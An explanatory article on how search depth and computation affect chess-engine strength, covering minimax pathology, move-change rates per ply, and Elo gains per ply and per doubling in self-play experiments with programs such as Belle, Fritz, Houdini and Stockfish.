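To reach depth 49, version 17 needs 357 million nodes and version 10 needs 120.6 billion, or 338 times as many. Version 17's branching factor is only 11% lower, but the difference compounds at every ply. Version 10 needs less than 7 times as many nodes as version 17 at depth 20, and 242 times as many at depth 40. At 1.3 million nodes per second on one core, reaching depth 49 would take version 17 less than five minutes and version 10 more than a day.

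These numbers are a bit noisy, because Stockfish's developers took each column from one search of one position. Version 17 more than doubles its node count between depths 48 and 49, so the ratio at depth 48 is 404 rather than 338. But branching factors are also low in positions other than the starting position. *Branching Factor of top engines*, a forum post about older programs, reports average branching factors from one ply to the next of 1.86 for Houdini 3 and 1.80 for Houdini 4 over 30 positions.

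Measured that way, Stockfish's trees grow even more slowly than the table suggests. From depth 20 to depth 49, version 17's node count rises by an average factor of 1.24 per ply, compared with 1.42 for version 10. The overall figure of 1.49 is higher because the first few plies require relatively many nodes. Doubling version 17's node count therefore adds about three plies of nominal depth.

Newer versions of Stockfish reach depth 49 with fewer nodes because they skip more moves and shorten more lines, so version 17 does not complete the same search with 1/338 of the work. The reported depth only counts completed rounds of iterative deepening, and Stockfish's *General terms* says there is "no simple connection to the actual depth searched". Stockfish 10 would reach a nominal depth of 43 with the 23 billion positions that Deep Blue searched in three minutes, but Deep Blue's 12 plies included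 every legal move.

Anyone can produce a large number for depth. In a forum discussion among Ajedrecista, syzygy and Jouni, in *Is Stockfish secret simply search depth?*, syzygy points out that it only takes enough pruning and reductions, without caring whether they hurt the search. Nor do Stockfish's developers aim for the lowest possible node count. Version 18 needs 21% more nodes than version 17 to reach depth 49, yet it is up to 46 Elo stronger. (The counts end with version 18. Stockfish 19 has since replaced it, with a further gain of up to 44 Elo.)

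An experiment on the *Useful data* page shows how much two searches of equal nominal depth can differ. Stockfish can calculate exact scores for the several best moves at the root instead of only the best one, which makes it examine the alternatives more thoroughly. At a fixed depth of 18, it plays about 64 Elo better when it scores five moves than when it scores one. With equal time, scoring five moves makes it 235 Elo weaker.

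## When looking further ahead changes the move, and whether it improves it

A deeper search ends in different positions but scores them with the same imperfect evaluation function. If that function is often wrong about positions one ply ahead, its scores ten plies ahead aren't obviously more useful, especially when a single wrong score among millions can decide the move. Programmers assumed that searching deeper helped because the programs that did so kept winning. Around 1980, Dana Nau and Donald Beal each showed that in some model games, minimax chooses worse moves the deeper it searches, an effect called *minimax pathology*.

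### How errors build up

Take a game without draws in which the player to move always has two moves. The evaluation function returns only "won" or "lost", and it is wrong about 10% of positions, at random. A program that searches one ply ahead then makes these errors:

- If the position is lost, both moves lead to positions that the opponent can win. The program sees this only if it scores both correctly, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Its error rate is 19%.
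- If exactly one move wins, the program calls the position lost when it misjudges the winning move and scores the other correctly. This has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%.
- If both moves win, the program has to misjudge both to go wrong, which has a probability of 1%.

One ply of search therefore almost doubles the errors in lost positions and reduces them in won ones. A position won for one player is lost for the other, so the two effects alternate from ply to ply. Over two plies, they multiply a small error rate by about 2q, where q is the share of won positions that have only one winning move. If the final results are independent of each other and wins are equally common at every depth, q is 0.76. An error rate of 10% then grows to about 14% after two plies and 19% after four.

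The program has more chances to go wrong when it has more moves to score. In a lost position with 35 moves, it would score all 35 correctly only 2.5% of the time.

Beal's model was of this two-valued kind. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, allowed evaluation functions with any finite number of values. In Nau's trees, every position has m + n moves. Wherever the choice matters, m of them are right and n are wrong. The errors of the evaluation function are independent and equally large at every depth. Nau proved that for almost every such function, and for all but a few values of m and n, the chance of choosing a right move approaches

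m / (m + n)

as the search gets deeper, provided it doesn't reach the end of the game. This is the chance of a right move for a player who chooses at random. The cause is that the moves increasingly often receive the same score, so that the program has to pick one of them blindly.

### A game where depth hurts

These trees are artificial, and the trouble may come from an evaluation function that never improves as the game goes on. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) therefore turned to a playable game that Judea Pearl had invented to study search efficiency.

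The board for a ten-move game has 32 by 32 squares, each randomly filled with a 1 (38% probability) or a 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away. The other does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square is left. If it contains a 1, the player who moved last wins. The natural evaluation function counts the remaining 1s. Nau calculated how often a program that uses it picks the winning half when the other half loses.

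Nau then changed only how the board is filled. In this *incremental* version, every move in the game tree gets a random value of +1 or −1, and a final square contains a 1 if the values on the path to it add up to more than zero. Two positions that share most of their history therefore tend to be about equally good. The table shows the share of right choices with ten moves left. The figures for the incremental game come from a larger set of simulations in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983).

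| Plies searched | Right choices, Pearl's game | Right choices, incremental game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67.5% | 92.0% |
| 3 | 66.3% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 65.8% | 96.9% |
| 7 | 65.6% | 98.3% |
| 8 | 58.1% | 98.8% |

(At nine plies both columns reach 100%, because the count settles the result when only one move is left.)

The evaluation function in Pearl's game gets much better towards the end. With one ply of search, the program chooses correctly 67% of the time ten moves from the end and 95% of the time three moves from the end. Deeper search uses these better scores and still does worse, so improvement later in the game isn't enough to prevent this pathology. As Nau recounts, Pearl calculated that for one class of games the error would have to fall by more than half with every ply to prevent it. Few chess programmers would have claimed that much for their evaluation functions, which were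 then notoriously poor in the endgame.

The effect of searching deeper also depends on the number of moves per position, as the 35-move example suggests. With seven moves left and two choices per position, searching five plies instead of one raised the share of correct moves in Pearl's game from 76% to 81%. With five choices per position, it lowered the share from 59% to 54%. In the incremental game with five choices, the share rose from 97% to almost 100%.

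Minimax causes part of the problem because it treats estimates as exact. Nau also tried Pearl's proposed rule, which treats each score as a probability. A position is lost only if every move in it fails, so the rule multiplies the moves' chances of failure. In Pearl's game with ten moves left, this raised the share of right choices at eight plies from 58% to 75%, and the pathology disappeared. But the rule won only 54% of 3,200 games against minimax at the same depth. Nau explained that it was clearly better only at certain points in the game, and that a player who profits from one mistake still has to play the rest of the game well. In the incremental game, the two rules made almost equally good choices.

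### Why chess mostly escapes

Chess is closer to the incremental game. A player who is a rook ahead is usually still a rook ahead after most sensible moves, so neighbouring positions have similar values. Such a player usually has several ways to win, and the program goes wrong only if it misjudges all of them. In the two-move example, this means a lower q. If only 30% of won positions had a single winning move, instead of 76%, the error rate would fall from 10% to about 7% after two plies and 5% after four. Below q = 0.5, a small error rate shrinks with depth instead of growing.

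Chess games can also end suddenly. Pearl found that the pathology disappeared when some lines in the tree ended early, at random depths. A search that runs into checkmate gets an exact score in place of an estimate, and a deeper search runs into more of them. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested this by running one program with two evaluation functions. With the function that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, deeper search made the play worse. With the function that recognised wins at various levels, it did not. (The same sudden endings are a hazard for Go-style programs that sample lines of play, since they can miss the one line that matters.)

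A third difference is that chess programs score positions on a fine scale. Lustrek, Gams and Bratko built a model in which both the true values and the estimates are real numbers, and it was not pathological in their experiments. They compared the model with chess programs and found its evaluations realistic.

A fine evaluation scale can help a program rank its moves. Suppose three moves are equally good, and the program's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of one pawn. The highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 pawns on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.75 pawns. If the program overrates all its options by about the same amount, their ranking doesn't suffer, and the smaller random error makes it more reliable. A program that can only score positions as "won" or "lost" can't average out small errors like this, and it ends up with many ties.

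According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), later work by Nau and others combined these explanations. Pathology is worst in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation function with few distinct values. Chess has the first property, but normally not the other two.

Looking further ahead sometimes makes a program's choice worse, an effect called pathology. Nau, Lustrek and colleagues (2010) looked for it in real games and found it in two chess endgames, a modified version of the African board game kalah, and a sliding-tile puzzle. They concluded that it is more common than researchers had thought. In chess, the programs' long record of success makes it very unlikely that pathology outweighs the gains from deeper search over a whole game.

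### How often one more ply changes the move

Searching deeper affects a game only when it changes the program's move. In 1985, the computer scientist Monroe Newborn hypothesized that the playing strength gained from an extra ply is proportional to how often that ply changes the program's preferred move. If a fifth ply changes the move in 30% of positions and a tenth in 15%, the tenth should add half as much strength. The hypothesis was attractive because it would let researchers predict the strength of future machines without playing any games. They could let a program search a set of positions for a very long time and record its preferred move after each round of iterative deepening.

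In 1997, Newborn and Robert Hyatt measured how often Hyatt's program Crafty changed its move when it searched one ply deeper, using 347 positions and depths of up to 14 plies. They expected the changes to become rarer, but the rate stayed at about 15 to 17% from 9 to 14 plies. Heinz (1999) repeated the experiment with the program DarkThought after removing four duplicate positions. Between 11 and 14 plies, both programs changed their move in 16% of searches on average. DarkThought's rate fell to 13.7% at the last ply, the only hint of a further decline.

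With 343 positions, a rate of 16% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so both experiments were too small to distinguish a level rate from a slow decline. Larger samples did show a decline. Schröder (2002), in *The law of diminishing returns*, posted statistics from more than 100,000 searches by the program Rebel in games against itself. The table compares these statistics with Crafty's results in Heinz's *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions* and *Experimental Results for the Middlegame Positions*.

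| Ply | Crafty, 106 opening positions | Crafty, 107 middlegame positions | Rebel, self-play games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 38.9% |
| 4 | 32.1% | 33.6% | 28.8% |
| 8 | 25.5% | 21.5% | 21.8% |
| 10 | 19.8% | 21.5% | 15.5% |
| 12 | 22.6% | 16.8% | 10.0% |
| 14 | 19.8% | 13.1% | 5.7% |

Rebel's rate falls much faster, but its sample changes with depth. Of the 113,768 searches that completed the second ply, only 6,911 reached the 14th. Rebel was playing with a clock, and the deepest searches were presumably in simple positions with few reasonable moves. The bottom of the column therefore makes the decline look steeper than it would be if Rebel had searched every position to 14 plies.

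Steenhuisen (2005) avoided this problem by searching to fixed depths. He ran Crafty to 20 plies on the positions from earlier experiments, and to 18 plies on a set of 4,500 opening positions. The chance of a new best move decreased exponentially with depth, and faster in positions closer to the end of the game. A slow exponential decline is easy to miss over a few plies. If the rate fell by a twentieth of its value with each ply, for example, it would go from 18% at 9 plies to about 14% at 14. The level stretch in the 1997 experiment may have been a slow decline like this, obscured by the small sample.

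Guid and Bratko (2007) ran Crafty, Rybka and Shredder on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. The programs changed their chosen move less often as they searched deeper, but how quickly the changes declined depended on the quality of the program's evaluation function and on how far ahead one side was. The phase of the game and the number of pieces left also had some effect. Two programs searching to the same depth can therefore gain different amounts from another ply, and a forecast based on Crafty may not apply to a program with a better evaluation function.

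### Whether the new move is better

Newborn's hypothesis holds only if changes of move are improvements, or at least are improvements about equally often at every depth. But in Nau's pathological trees, the program ends up choosing at random among tied moves, so it would keep changing its move at a high rate while its play got worse.

In chess, many changes are between good moves with almost the same score, where a small shift puts a different one on top, as Heinz explains in *Experimental Results*. Some programs also score positions differently at odd and even depths, depending on which side has the last move, and so alternate between two moves. Heinz therefore counted separately how often the new move was "fresh", meaning that it had not been the program's choice at any earlier depth. Only 30 to 50% of the new moves were fresh. When DarkThought reached the 14th ply in the middlegame positions,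 for example, it changed its move 16 times. Four of the new moves were fresh, and eight were the same as its choice two plies earlier.

The share of fresh moves varied a lot from ply to ply and was often lower in deep searches. In the middlegame positions, DarkThought's share fell from 56% at the fifth ply to 25% at the 14th. But on average, a sizable share of the new moves was fresh even in deep searches, which Heinz took as support for Newborn's hypothesis. This shows that deep searches keep finding moves that shallower searches never chose. But a fresh move can be no better than the old one, and a program that returns to an earlier choice may be correcting a mistake.

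The total rate of move changes can also fall for reasons that have little to do with finding fresh moves. In late middlegames and endgames, both programs changed their move less often from the ninth ply on. *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions* attributes this mainly to fewer returns to the move chosen two plies earlier. Fresh moves were about as common as in the other positions.

A deeper search may often change a program's evaluation sharply without finding a better move. Schröder also counted how often Rebel's score changed by half a pawn or more. From the 12th ply to the 16th, the rate of changed moves fell from 10.0% to 2.9%, while the rate of these large score changes rose from 4.2% to 5.1%. Schröder warned that the count includes positions where one side is already a rook or queen ahead and large swings mean little.

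The value of changing a move varies greatly. If a deeper search changes four moves in a game, three of the changes may replace one good move with another, while the fourth saves a rook. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, measured this value position by position, using more than 12 million online games. They had Stockfish choose a move after searching to depth 1 and again after searching to depth 15, and defined the benefit of further thought as the improvement in move quality. The benefit is zero when both searches pick the same move, as with an obvious recapture, and large when the natural-looking move loses to a tactic several plies later.

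This method uses the deep search as its approximation of the truth, so it can't detect positions where searching deeper makes the choice worse. It is better at showing where extra search matters. In games with ten minutes per player, human players spent a few seconds longer on average in positions where the benefit of extra search was high than in those where it was near zero. The relationship was closer among stronger players, and also when Russek and colleagues took into account only what a player could know before thinking, since nobody can see in advance exactly which positions hide a tactic.

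## What one more ply is worth in chess

An extra ply is worth its computing time only if it wins more games. Experimenters measure this with self-play matches in which one copy of a program searches one ply deeper than the other.

### About 200 Elo per ply

Ken Thompson ran the first experiment to measure the value of an extra ply, using Belle, a machine with special-purpose chess hardware that had won the computer world championship in 1980. In 1982, he reported five 20-game matches between versions of Belle whose search depths differed by one ply, covering depths from 3 to 8 plies. The 4-ply version took 16 of the 20 points from the 3-ply version, and the 5-ply version took 14.5 from the 4-ply version. Over all five matches, an extra ply gained 246 Elo on average, which corresponds to a score of about 80%.

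A year later, Thompson and Joe Condon, who had designed Belle's hardware, played every version from 4 to 9 plies against every other. The average gain was 217 Elo per ply, and the ratings seemed to rise a little more slowly from 6 plies on. In 2005, Thompson recalled that the curve had to flatten somewhere, but that Belle was still on the steep part and nobody could tell where it would flatten. He had estimated at the time, from a rough calculation, that 12 or 13 plies would be enough to compete for the world title. Deep Blue averaged 12.2 plies when it beat Kasparov, although it also judged positions much better than Belle.

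Other programmers repeated the experiment with their own programs. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, lists the results. (Lotech was a version of Hitech with less chess knowledge.)

| Year | Program | Depths | Elo per ply | Games per match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1982 | Belle | 3–8 | 246 | 20 |
| 1983 | Belle | 4–9 | 217 | 20 |
| 1990 | Hitech / Lotech | 4–9 | 195 / 232 | 16 |
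| 1996 | Phoenix | 3–9 | 228 | 20 |
| 1997 | The Turk | 3–9 | about 200 | 80 |

In these experiments, the deeper version kept scoring between 70 and 80%, with no clear downward trend up to 9 plies, although almost everyone had expected the gain from an extra ply to shrink at greater depths. The Turk's scores rose from 6 plies on.

### Why twenty games decide so little

In the newsgroup thread *Suggested chess experiment*, Arsenault (1999) proposed playing the program Fritz against itself with one side searching an extra ply, and guessed that 16 games per match would give 95% confidence. Ernst Heinz, who had studied how often deeper searches change a program's move, replied that it would take 500 to 1,000 games.

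Belle's match at 5 plies against 4 shows why. The score was w = 14.5/20 = 72.5%, or +168 Elo. Heinz counts two draws as one win and one loss, which gives a standard error of

s = √(w(1 − w)/n) = √(0.725 × 0.275/20) = 0.10

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 53% to 92%. This corresponds to a gain of 20 to 426 Elo points from the extra ply. With the same score over 1,000 games, the interval would be 145 to 193 points.

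Twenty games are just about enough to show that the deeper version is stronger. To show diminishing returns, an experimenter has to compare two such matches, each with its own error. Belle's score dropped from 80% at 4 plies to 72.5% at 5, but the standard error of that difference is 13 percentage points. Both this drop and the lack of any drop in the later matches could easily be chance. If the true scores at two depths were 75% and 70%, a difference of 44 Elo, each match would need about 640 games for the difference to reach two standard errors.

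The larger experiments of the time also had problems. In 1988, Szabo and Szabo played 6,882 games with the program TechMate on two linked Atari computers, varying the time per move instead of the depth. They found slight signs of diminishing returns at long thinking times, but the versions with long thinking times had played the fewest games. With 80 games per match, The Turk's scores had a 95% margin of error of more than 9 percentage points either way, so the true scores could have been rising or falling.

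Heinz also complained that "fixed depth" meant different things in different programs. Programmers usually stopped iterative deepening at a chosen depth but left all extensions and pruning switched on, so the plies in these experiments are nominal.

### Errors that hide the effect

Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) argued in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that returns in chess do diminish, but that programs searching up to 9 plies make so many errors that match results don't show it. The unusual length of self-play games also obscures the effect, because it gives the weaker side more chances to go wrong.

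Suppose the shallower version makes a serious mistake on 5% of its moves and the deeper version on 3%. In a game of 60 moves by each side, the chance that neither makes one is 0.95^60 × 0.97^60, which is less than 1%. In nearly every game, at least one side gets a chance to win, and the deeper version gets more of these chances. If both error rates are ten times lower, 62% of the games contain no serious mistake and presumably end in draws. The deeper version still makes serious mistakes at a 40% lower rate than its opponent, but it gets far fewer chances to win. If this explanation is right, match scores can stay high for several plies while each ply prevents fewer and fewer mistakes, and they drop only when mistakes become rare.

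Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, call the earlier linear results misleading and attribute them to properties of chess and chess programs. Heinz welcomed the attempt but doubted that its claims would survive rigorous statistical testing. The argument lacked a long series of matches in which the gain from an extra ply visibly fell.

### Fritz 6: the gain halves

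Heinz then ran almost exactly the experiment that Arsenault had proposed. He used Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs, and its publisher, ChessBase, added self-play features at his request. He played seven matches, one for each depth from 6 to 12 plies, against a version that searched one ply less. Fritz chose openings at random from its own book and played each one twice, with colours reversed. Both sides had the same amount of memory for the transposition table, and Heinz switched off learning and endgame tables. To check the openings, he also played 2,500 games between identical 8-ply versions, in which White scored 51.4%.

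His first report covered 14,650 games in the seven matches, and he later extended each match to 3,000 games. Haworth's *Self-play* (2002) gives the completed results, with wins and losses counted for the deeper version.

| Depths | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Elo gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 v 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 71.5% | +159 |
| 7 v 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 72.5% | +169 |
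| 8 v 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 68.8% | +137 |
| 9 v 8 | 47.8% | 41.2% | 11.1% | 68.4% | +134 |
| 10 v 9 | 41.7% | 48.4% | 9.9% | 65.9% | +115 |
| 11 v 10 | 37.5% | 50.8% | 11.7% | 62.9% | +92 |
| 12 v 11 | 35.3% | 53.1% | 11.6% | 61.8% | +84 |

The gain from an extra ply fell from 169 Elo at 7 plies to 84 at 12. The deeper version lost about 11% of the games at nearly every depth, but draws replaced more of its wins as depth increased. This fits Junghanns and colleagues' explanation, because draws should become common once serious mistakes become rare. Game length didn't matter much here, because the average stayed between 63 and 68 moves in Heinz's first report.

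Part of the decline in Elo comes from the draws, since every draw pulls the score towards 50%. But the deeper version's wins per loss also fell, from 5.6 at 7 plies to 3.0 at 12.

Haworth recalculated the errors without treating draws as half wins and half losses. If d is the share of draws, the variance per game is w(1 − w) − d/4. In the 12-ply match, this reduces the standard error from 0.9 to 0.6 percentage points (about 4 Elo). The same method gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 76 to 93 Elo for the value of the 12th ply and 159 to 180 Elo for the 7th.

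Because a program's evaluation may favour whichever side has just moved, Haworth also compared every second match. He was more than 99.9% confident that the score falls from 6 to 8, 10 and 12 plies, and from 7 to 9 and 11. Some neighbouring matches are too close to separate, and he was only 68% confident that the 9th ply gained less than the 8th. The data for the 9th ply are also a little odd. Heinz first reported a score of 66.4%, or +118 Elo, from 2,500 games. If the final total includes those games, the deeper version must have scored 78% in the remaining 500, which is very hard to explain by chance. Using +118 instead of +134 would make the decline in the table smoother.

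The results also bear on Newborn's hypothesis that the strength a program gains from an extra ply is proportional to how often that ply changes its move. Heinz's own program, DarkThought, still changed its move about 15% of the time at 16 plies, hardly less often than at 9. Fritz's gain from an extra ply fell by more than a third between 9 and 12 plies. Unless Fritz's rate of move changes fell much faster than DarkThought's, its changes at greater depths added less strength on average than its changes at shallower ones.

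A single program can't show how general the decline is. *Search Versus Knowledge Revisited Again* (Sadikov and Bratko, 2006) confirmed that the returns from deeper search diminish in chess and found that the amount of knowledge in a program affects the depth at which they start to diminish.

### Beyond 12 plies

In a programmers' forum, Schröder, in *Diminishing return*, reported that his program ProDeo gained 93 Elo from a 15th ply. That match had only 101 games, so by the formula above, the true gain could be anywhere from about 30 to 170. In reply, the programmer Daniel Shawul played some 59,000 games with his own program, Scorpio, at depths from 6 to 15 plies. He found that the ratings closely followed the curve

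rating = 1037 × ln(depth) − 2397

The table compares Scorpio's gains with Fritz's and with the gains that this curve gives.

| Deeper version | Fritz 6 | Scorpio | Curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 169 | 154 | 160 |
| 8 | 137 | 135 | 138 |
| 9 | 134 | 122 | 122 |
| 10 | 115 | 114 | 109 |
| 11 | 92 | 100 | 99 |
| 12 | 84 | 93 | 90 |
| 13 | – | 84 | 83 |
| 14 | – | 70 | 77 |
| 15 | – | 71 | 72 |

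Two unrelated programs, about a decade apart, produced almost the same numbers. On this curve, the gain from one more ply is roughly 1037 divided by the depth, so it halves when the depth doubles.

Shawul saw little sign of diminishing returns at the larger depths, because a logarithm never levels off and would eventually pass 20,000 Elo. Another forum member, Ajedrecista, calculated that reaching that rating would take more than 200 million plies, while the longest possible chess game has around 12,000. Perfect play must set an upper limit on Elo, but a curve fitted to ten depths can't show where that limit is.

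Whether returns diminish also depends on what counts as an equal increase in depth. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Depth* quotes the objection that 6 plies against 5 should be compared with 12 against 10, because both give the deeper side 20% more depth. By that standard, Fritz's returns didn't diminish, since the 6th ply gained 159 Elo and the 11th and 12th together gained 176. But each ply multiplies the work, so going from 10 plies to 12 takes far more additional computation than going from 5 to 6. Even going from 10 to 11 takes more.

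In 2013, Diogo Ferreira extended the experiment to 20 plies. He ran 24,000 games with Houdini 1.5a at depths from 6 to 20, and the gain from each extra ply fell from about 142 Elo to about 66 as depth increased.

Ferreira also related these depths to human ratings. He estimated a rating for Houdini at 20 plies by analysing the quality of play in the 2013 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world championship. Subtracting 66 Elo for each ply below 20 puts grandmaster strength, about 2,500 on the FIDE scale, at a little over 14 plies.

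This estimate is much less certain than the match results. Ferreira's matches show that the plies below 20 were worth more than 66 Elo each. At 66 Elo per ply, the six plies from 14 to 20 imply a rating of about 2,900 at 20 plies. If the gain instead fell evenly from 142 to 66 over the whole range, a program would reach grandmaster strength at about 15 plies. The difference is larger at shallower depths, where a 6-ply search would have a rating below 1,500 instead of nearly 2,000.

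The starting point is also uncertain, because it comes from a single event with eight of the world's best players. An error of 100 Elo in the starting point would move the grandmaster level by a ply and a half. More seriously, rating gaps between copies of Houdini may not carry over to games against people. If each ply gained 40 Elo against humans instead of 66, the grandmaster level would be at 10 plies.

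Even a correct figure would apply only to Houdini, since the same nominal depth means a different search in another program.

### From plies to doublings

A faster computer provides more nodes, and how much depth they buy depends on the program. If each extra ply multiplies the number of nodes by B, it takes log2(B) doublings of computation to search one ply deeper. Therefore

Elo per doubling = Elo per ply / log2(B)

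Thompson assumed a branching factor of 5.5 for Belle, so each extra ply required log2(5.5) = 2.46 doublings in speed. Belle's gain of 246 Elo per ply was therefore 100 Elo per doubling, which agrees with an estimate Newborn had made by comparing programs' speeds with their tournament results. In the second Belle experiment, the gain was 217 Elo per ply, or 88 Elo per doubling.

Schröder put ProDeo's branching factor at roughly 2, so each extra ply takes about one doubling of computation, and the 93 Elo gained from the 15th ply is also the gain per doubling. An extra ply gained ProDeo less than half as much Elo as it gained Belle, but a doubling of computation gained the two programs almost the same amount. The comparison is rough because both experiments had few games. A drop in Elo per ply from one program to another doesn't necessarily mean that computation has become less useful, since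 the newer program may need less of it to reach each ply.

Within one program, B changes less, so a large drop in Elo per ply usually does mean a drop per doubling. For Fritz's 12th ply, the size of the result depends heavily on B:

| Assumed B | Doublings per ply | Elo per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 2.58 | 32 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 53 |
| 2 | 1 | 84 |

For this conversion, B has to be the growth factor from one ply to the next at the depth in question, not the overall average N^(1/d). For Stockfish 17, using the overall average of 1.49 instead of the 1.24 measured at larger depths would nearly halve the estimated Elo per doubling.

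Experimenters can avoid the conversion by varying the computation directly. TechMate gained an average of 156 Elo when its thinking time doubled. In 1994, Mysliwietz ran the program Zugzwang on different numbers of processors and measured an average gain of 109 Elo per doubling over nine doublings, with no sign of a decline. Each match had only 50 games, however, and Heinz estimated that the true gain could be between 76 and 143. Weak programs can still gain this much today. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that a small neural network rose from about 2,330 Elo at 64 searches per move to 2,710 at 400, or about 140 Elo per doubling.

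### Checkers and Othello

Researchers had noticed diminishing returns in checkers and Othello before anyone demonstrated them in chess. In 1992 the checkers program Chinook lost a 40-game match to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, winning two games to his four. Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) then argued in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* that extra search eventually stops being worth the computing time, and that checkers programs were close to that point. They described their evidence as anecdotal.

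Chinook's programmers also played matches between versions with different search depths and found diminishing returns, but they played too few games, as in the early chess experiments. Fierz (2003), in *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, calculated that 40 games per match left an uncertainty of 5 or 6 percentage points, too much to support their conclusion. Fierz then played much longer matches with his own checkers program and got the same result with statistical significance.

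His explanation depends on the rules of checkers. Players must capture when they can, so the pieces disappear quickly, and a program soon reaches positions it can look up in an endgame database. By 1994, the Chinook team had solved all positions with up to eight pieces. A program with such a database can only go wrong in the first 10 to 20 moves or so, and a deeper search shortens this phase by reaching the database earlier. Suppose that going from 15 to 17 plies reduces the error rate per move by as much as going from 17 to 19. If the program can go wrong on ten moves in the first case and eight in the second, the second step still prevents fewer errors per game.

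A chess program typically plays about 100 moves before endgame tables take over, and a few extra plies hardly change that number. Fierz therefore predicted that if he was right about checkers, chess would not show the same diminishing returns. But Fritz played without endgame tables, and its gain per ply had already fallen by half. Returns in chess evidently diminish for another reason, most likely because both sides make fewer mistakes that lose the game.

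## Why each doubling of computation gains less in chess

In matches where one copy of a chess program gets twice as many nodes or twice as much time as the other, the gain has ranged from 14 to 335 Elo. The largest gains come from tiny searches.

### The measured curves

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) started with Stockfish 8, a 2016 version without a neural network, searching 17.5 million nodes per move, and halved the number of nodes twelve times, with a match at each step. Laskos (2013), in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, used Houdini 3, one of the strongest programs of its time, and went from 2,000 nodes per move to 4 million. The first column below gives the larger of the two searches in each match, rounded down slightly for Stockfish.

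| Nodes per move | Stockfish 8, Elo per doubling | Houdini 3, Elo per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | – | 303 |
| 8,000 | 335 | 280 |
| 16,000 | 201 | 237 |
| 32,000 | 277 | 208 |
| 64,000 | 86 | 179 |
| 128,000 | 175 | 156 |
| 256,000 | 53 | 136 |
| 512,000 | 67 | 134 |
| 1 million | 108 | 115 |
| 2 million | 35 | 93 |
| 4 million | 28 | 79 |
| 8 million | 20 | – |
| 16 million | 14 | – |

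The Stockfish column is noisy because the matches with large searches had only about 100 games each, while those with small searches had 1,000. A gain of 14 Elo from 100 games has a standard error of 15 to 35 Elo, depending on the number of draws, so the last doubling may have gained nothing or 40 Elo. Averaging over four doublings at a time reduces the noise, and the average gain falls from 225 Elo for the smallest searches to 101 in the middle and 24 for the largest. Houdini's column is smoother because each match had between 1,000 and 5,000 games.

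In *Doubling of time control*, a tester who posts as fastgm varied the time instead. The program Komodo 9.3 started with 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, and fastgm doubled this eight times, with 3,000 games at each step. The successive doublings gained 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 Elo.

Each doubling of Komodo's thinking time added about two plies to its average nominal depth (1.96 for the first doubling and 1.91 for the last), but the strength gained per ply fell from about 73 Elo to 27.

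In matches from October 2021, newer programs played from balanced openings. Each side had a fixed average time per move, and one side had twice as long as the other.

| Program | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | +38 | +35 | +15 | +24 |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | 3,650 | +52 | +43 | +35 | +24 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | +88 | +81 | +74 | +54 |
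| ProDeo 3.1 | 2,800 | +127 | +92 | +112 | +88 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | +121 | +114 | +124 | +112 |

Given the same time per move, the stronger programs gain less from each doubling of computation. They also draw more often. Stockfish 14 drew 83 to 89% of its games, compared with 36 to 44% for Fruit.

The curve looks nearly flat in even larger searches. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* covers more than 110,000 games by Stockfish and the neural-network program Leela Chess Zero, with up to 256 million nodes per move, although only a few hundred games used the largest searches. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, put the gain per doubling at "almost 0" for today's top programs. Another forum member, syzygy, objected that this would mean one could halve the time repeatedly without losing strength.

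The Stockfish project's own data show a gain well above zero. In matches between copies of the same version, 20% more time added 28 to 39 Elo in every version from 5 to 17.1. Version 17.1 gained 29 Elo, or about 110 for a full doubling if the rate stayed the same. On the same assumption, version 14's gain of 30 Elo comes to about 116 per doubling, three times as much as in the 2021 matches. About half of the games in Stockfish's test were draws, compared with 83% or more in the 2021 matches.

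The same version of a program can show a large or a small gain from doubled computation, depending on the test. The gain may shrink because programs are approaching perfect play and have few mistakes left to correct. Draws may also hide real differences in strength, and programmers may have tuned their programs for certain speeds. More than one of these explanations can be true. If play is nearly perfect, more computation can't improve it much, but if draws are hiding the improvement, the moves are still getting better.

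### Draws hide differences in strength

Top programs of similar strength draw almost every game from a balanced opening. Stockfish's FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner clearly plays better but scores only 58.5%, a lead of 60 Elo. Without the 79 draws, the same wins and losses would give a lead of about 390 Elo.

Draws account for part of the decline in Houdini's results. Between the smallest and largest searches, the share of draws rose from 16% to 61%, and the gain per doubling fell by 74%, from 303 Elo to 79. If only wins and losses counted, the gain would have fallen by 46%, from 416 Elo to 223. The side with more nodes also won fewer games for each one it lost, 11 in the smallest searches and 3.6 in the largest.

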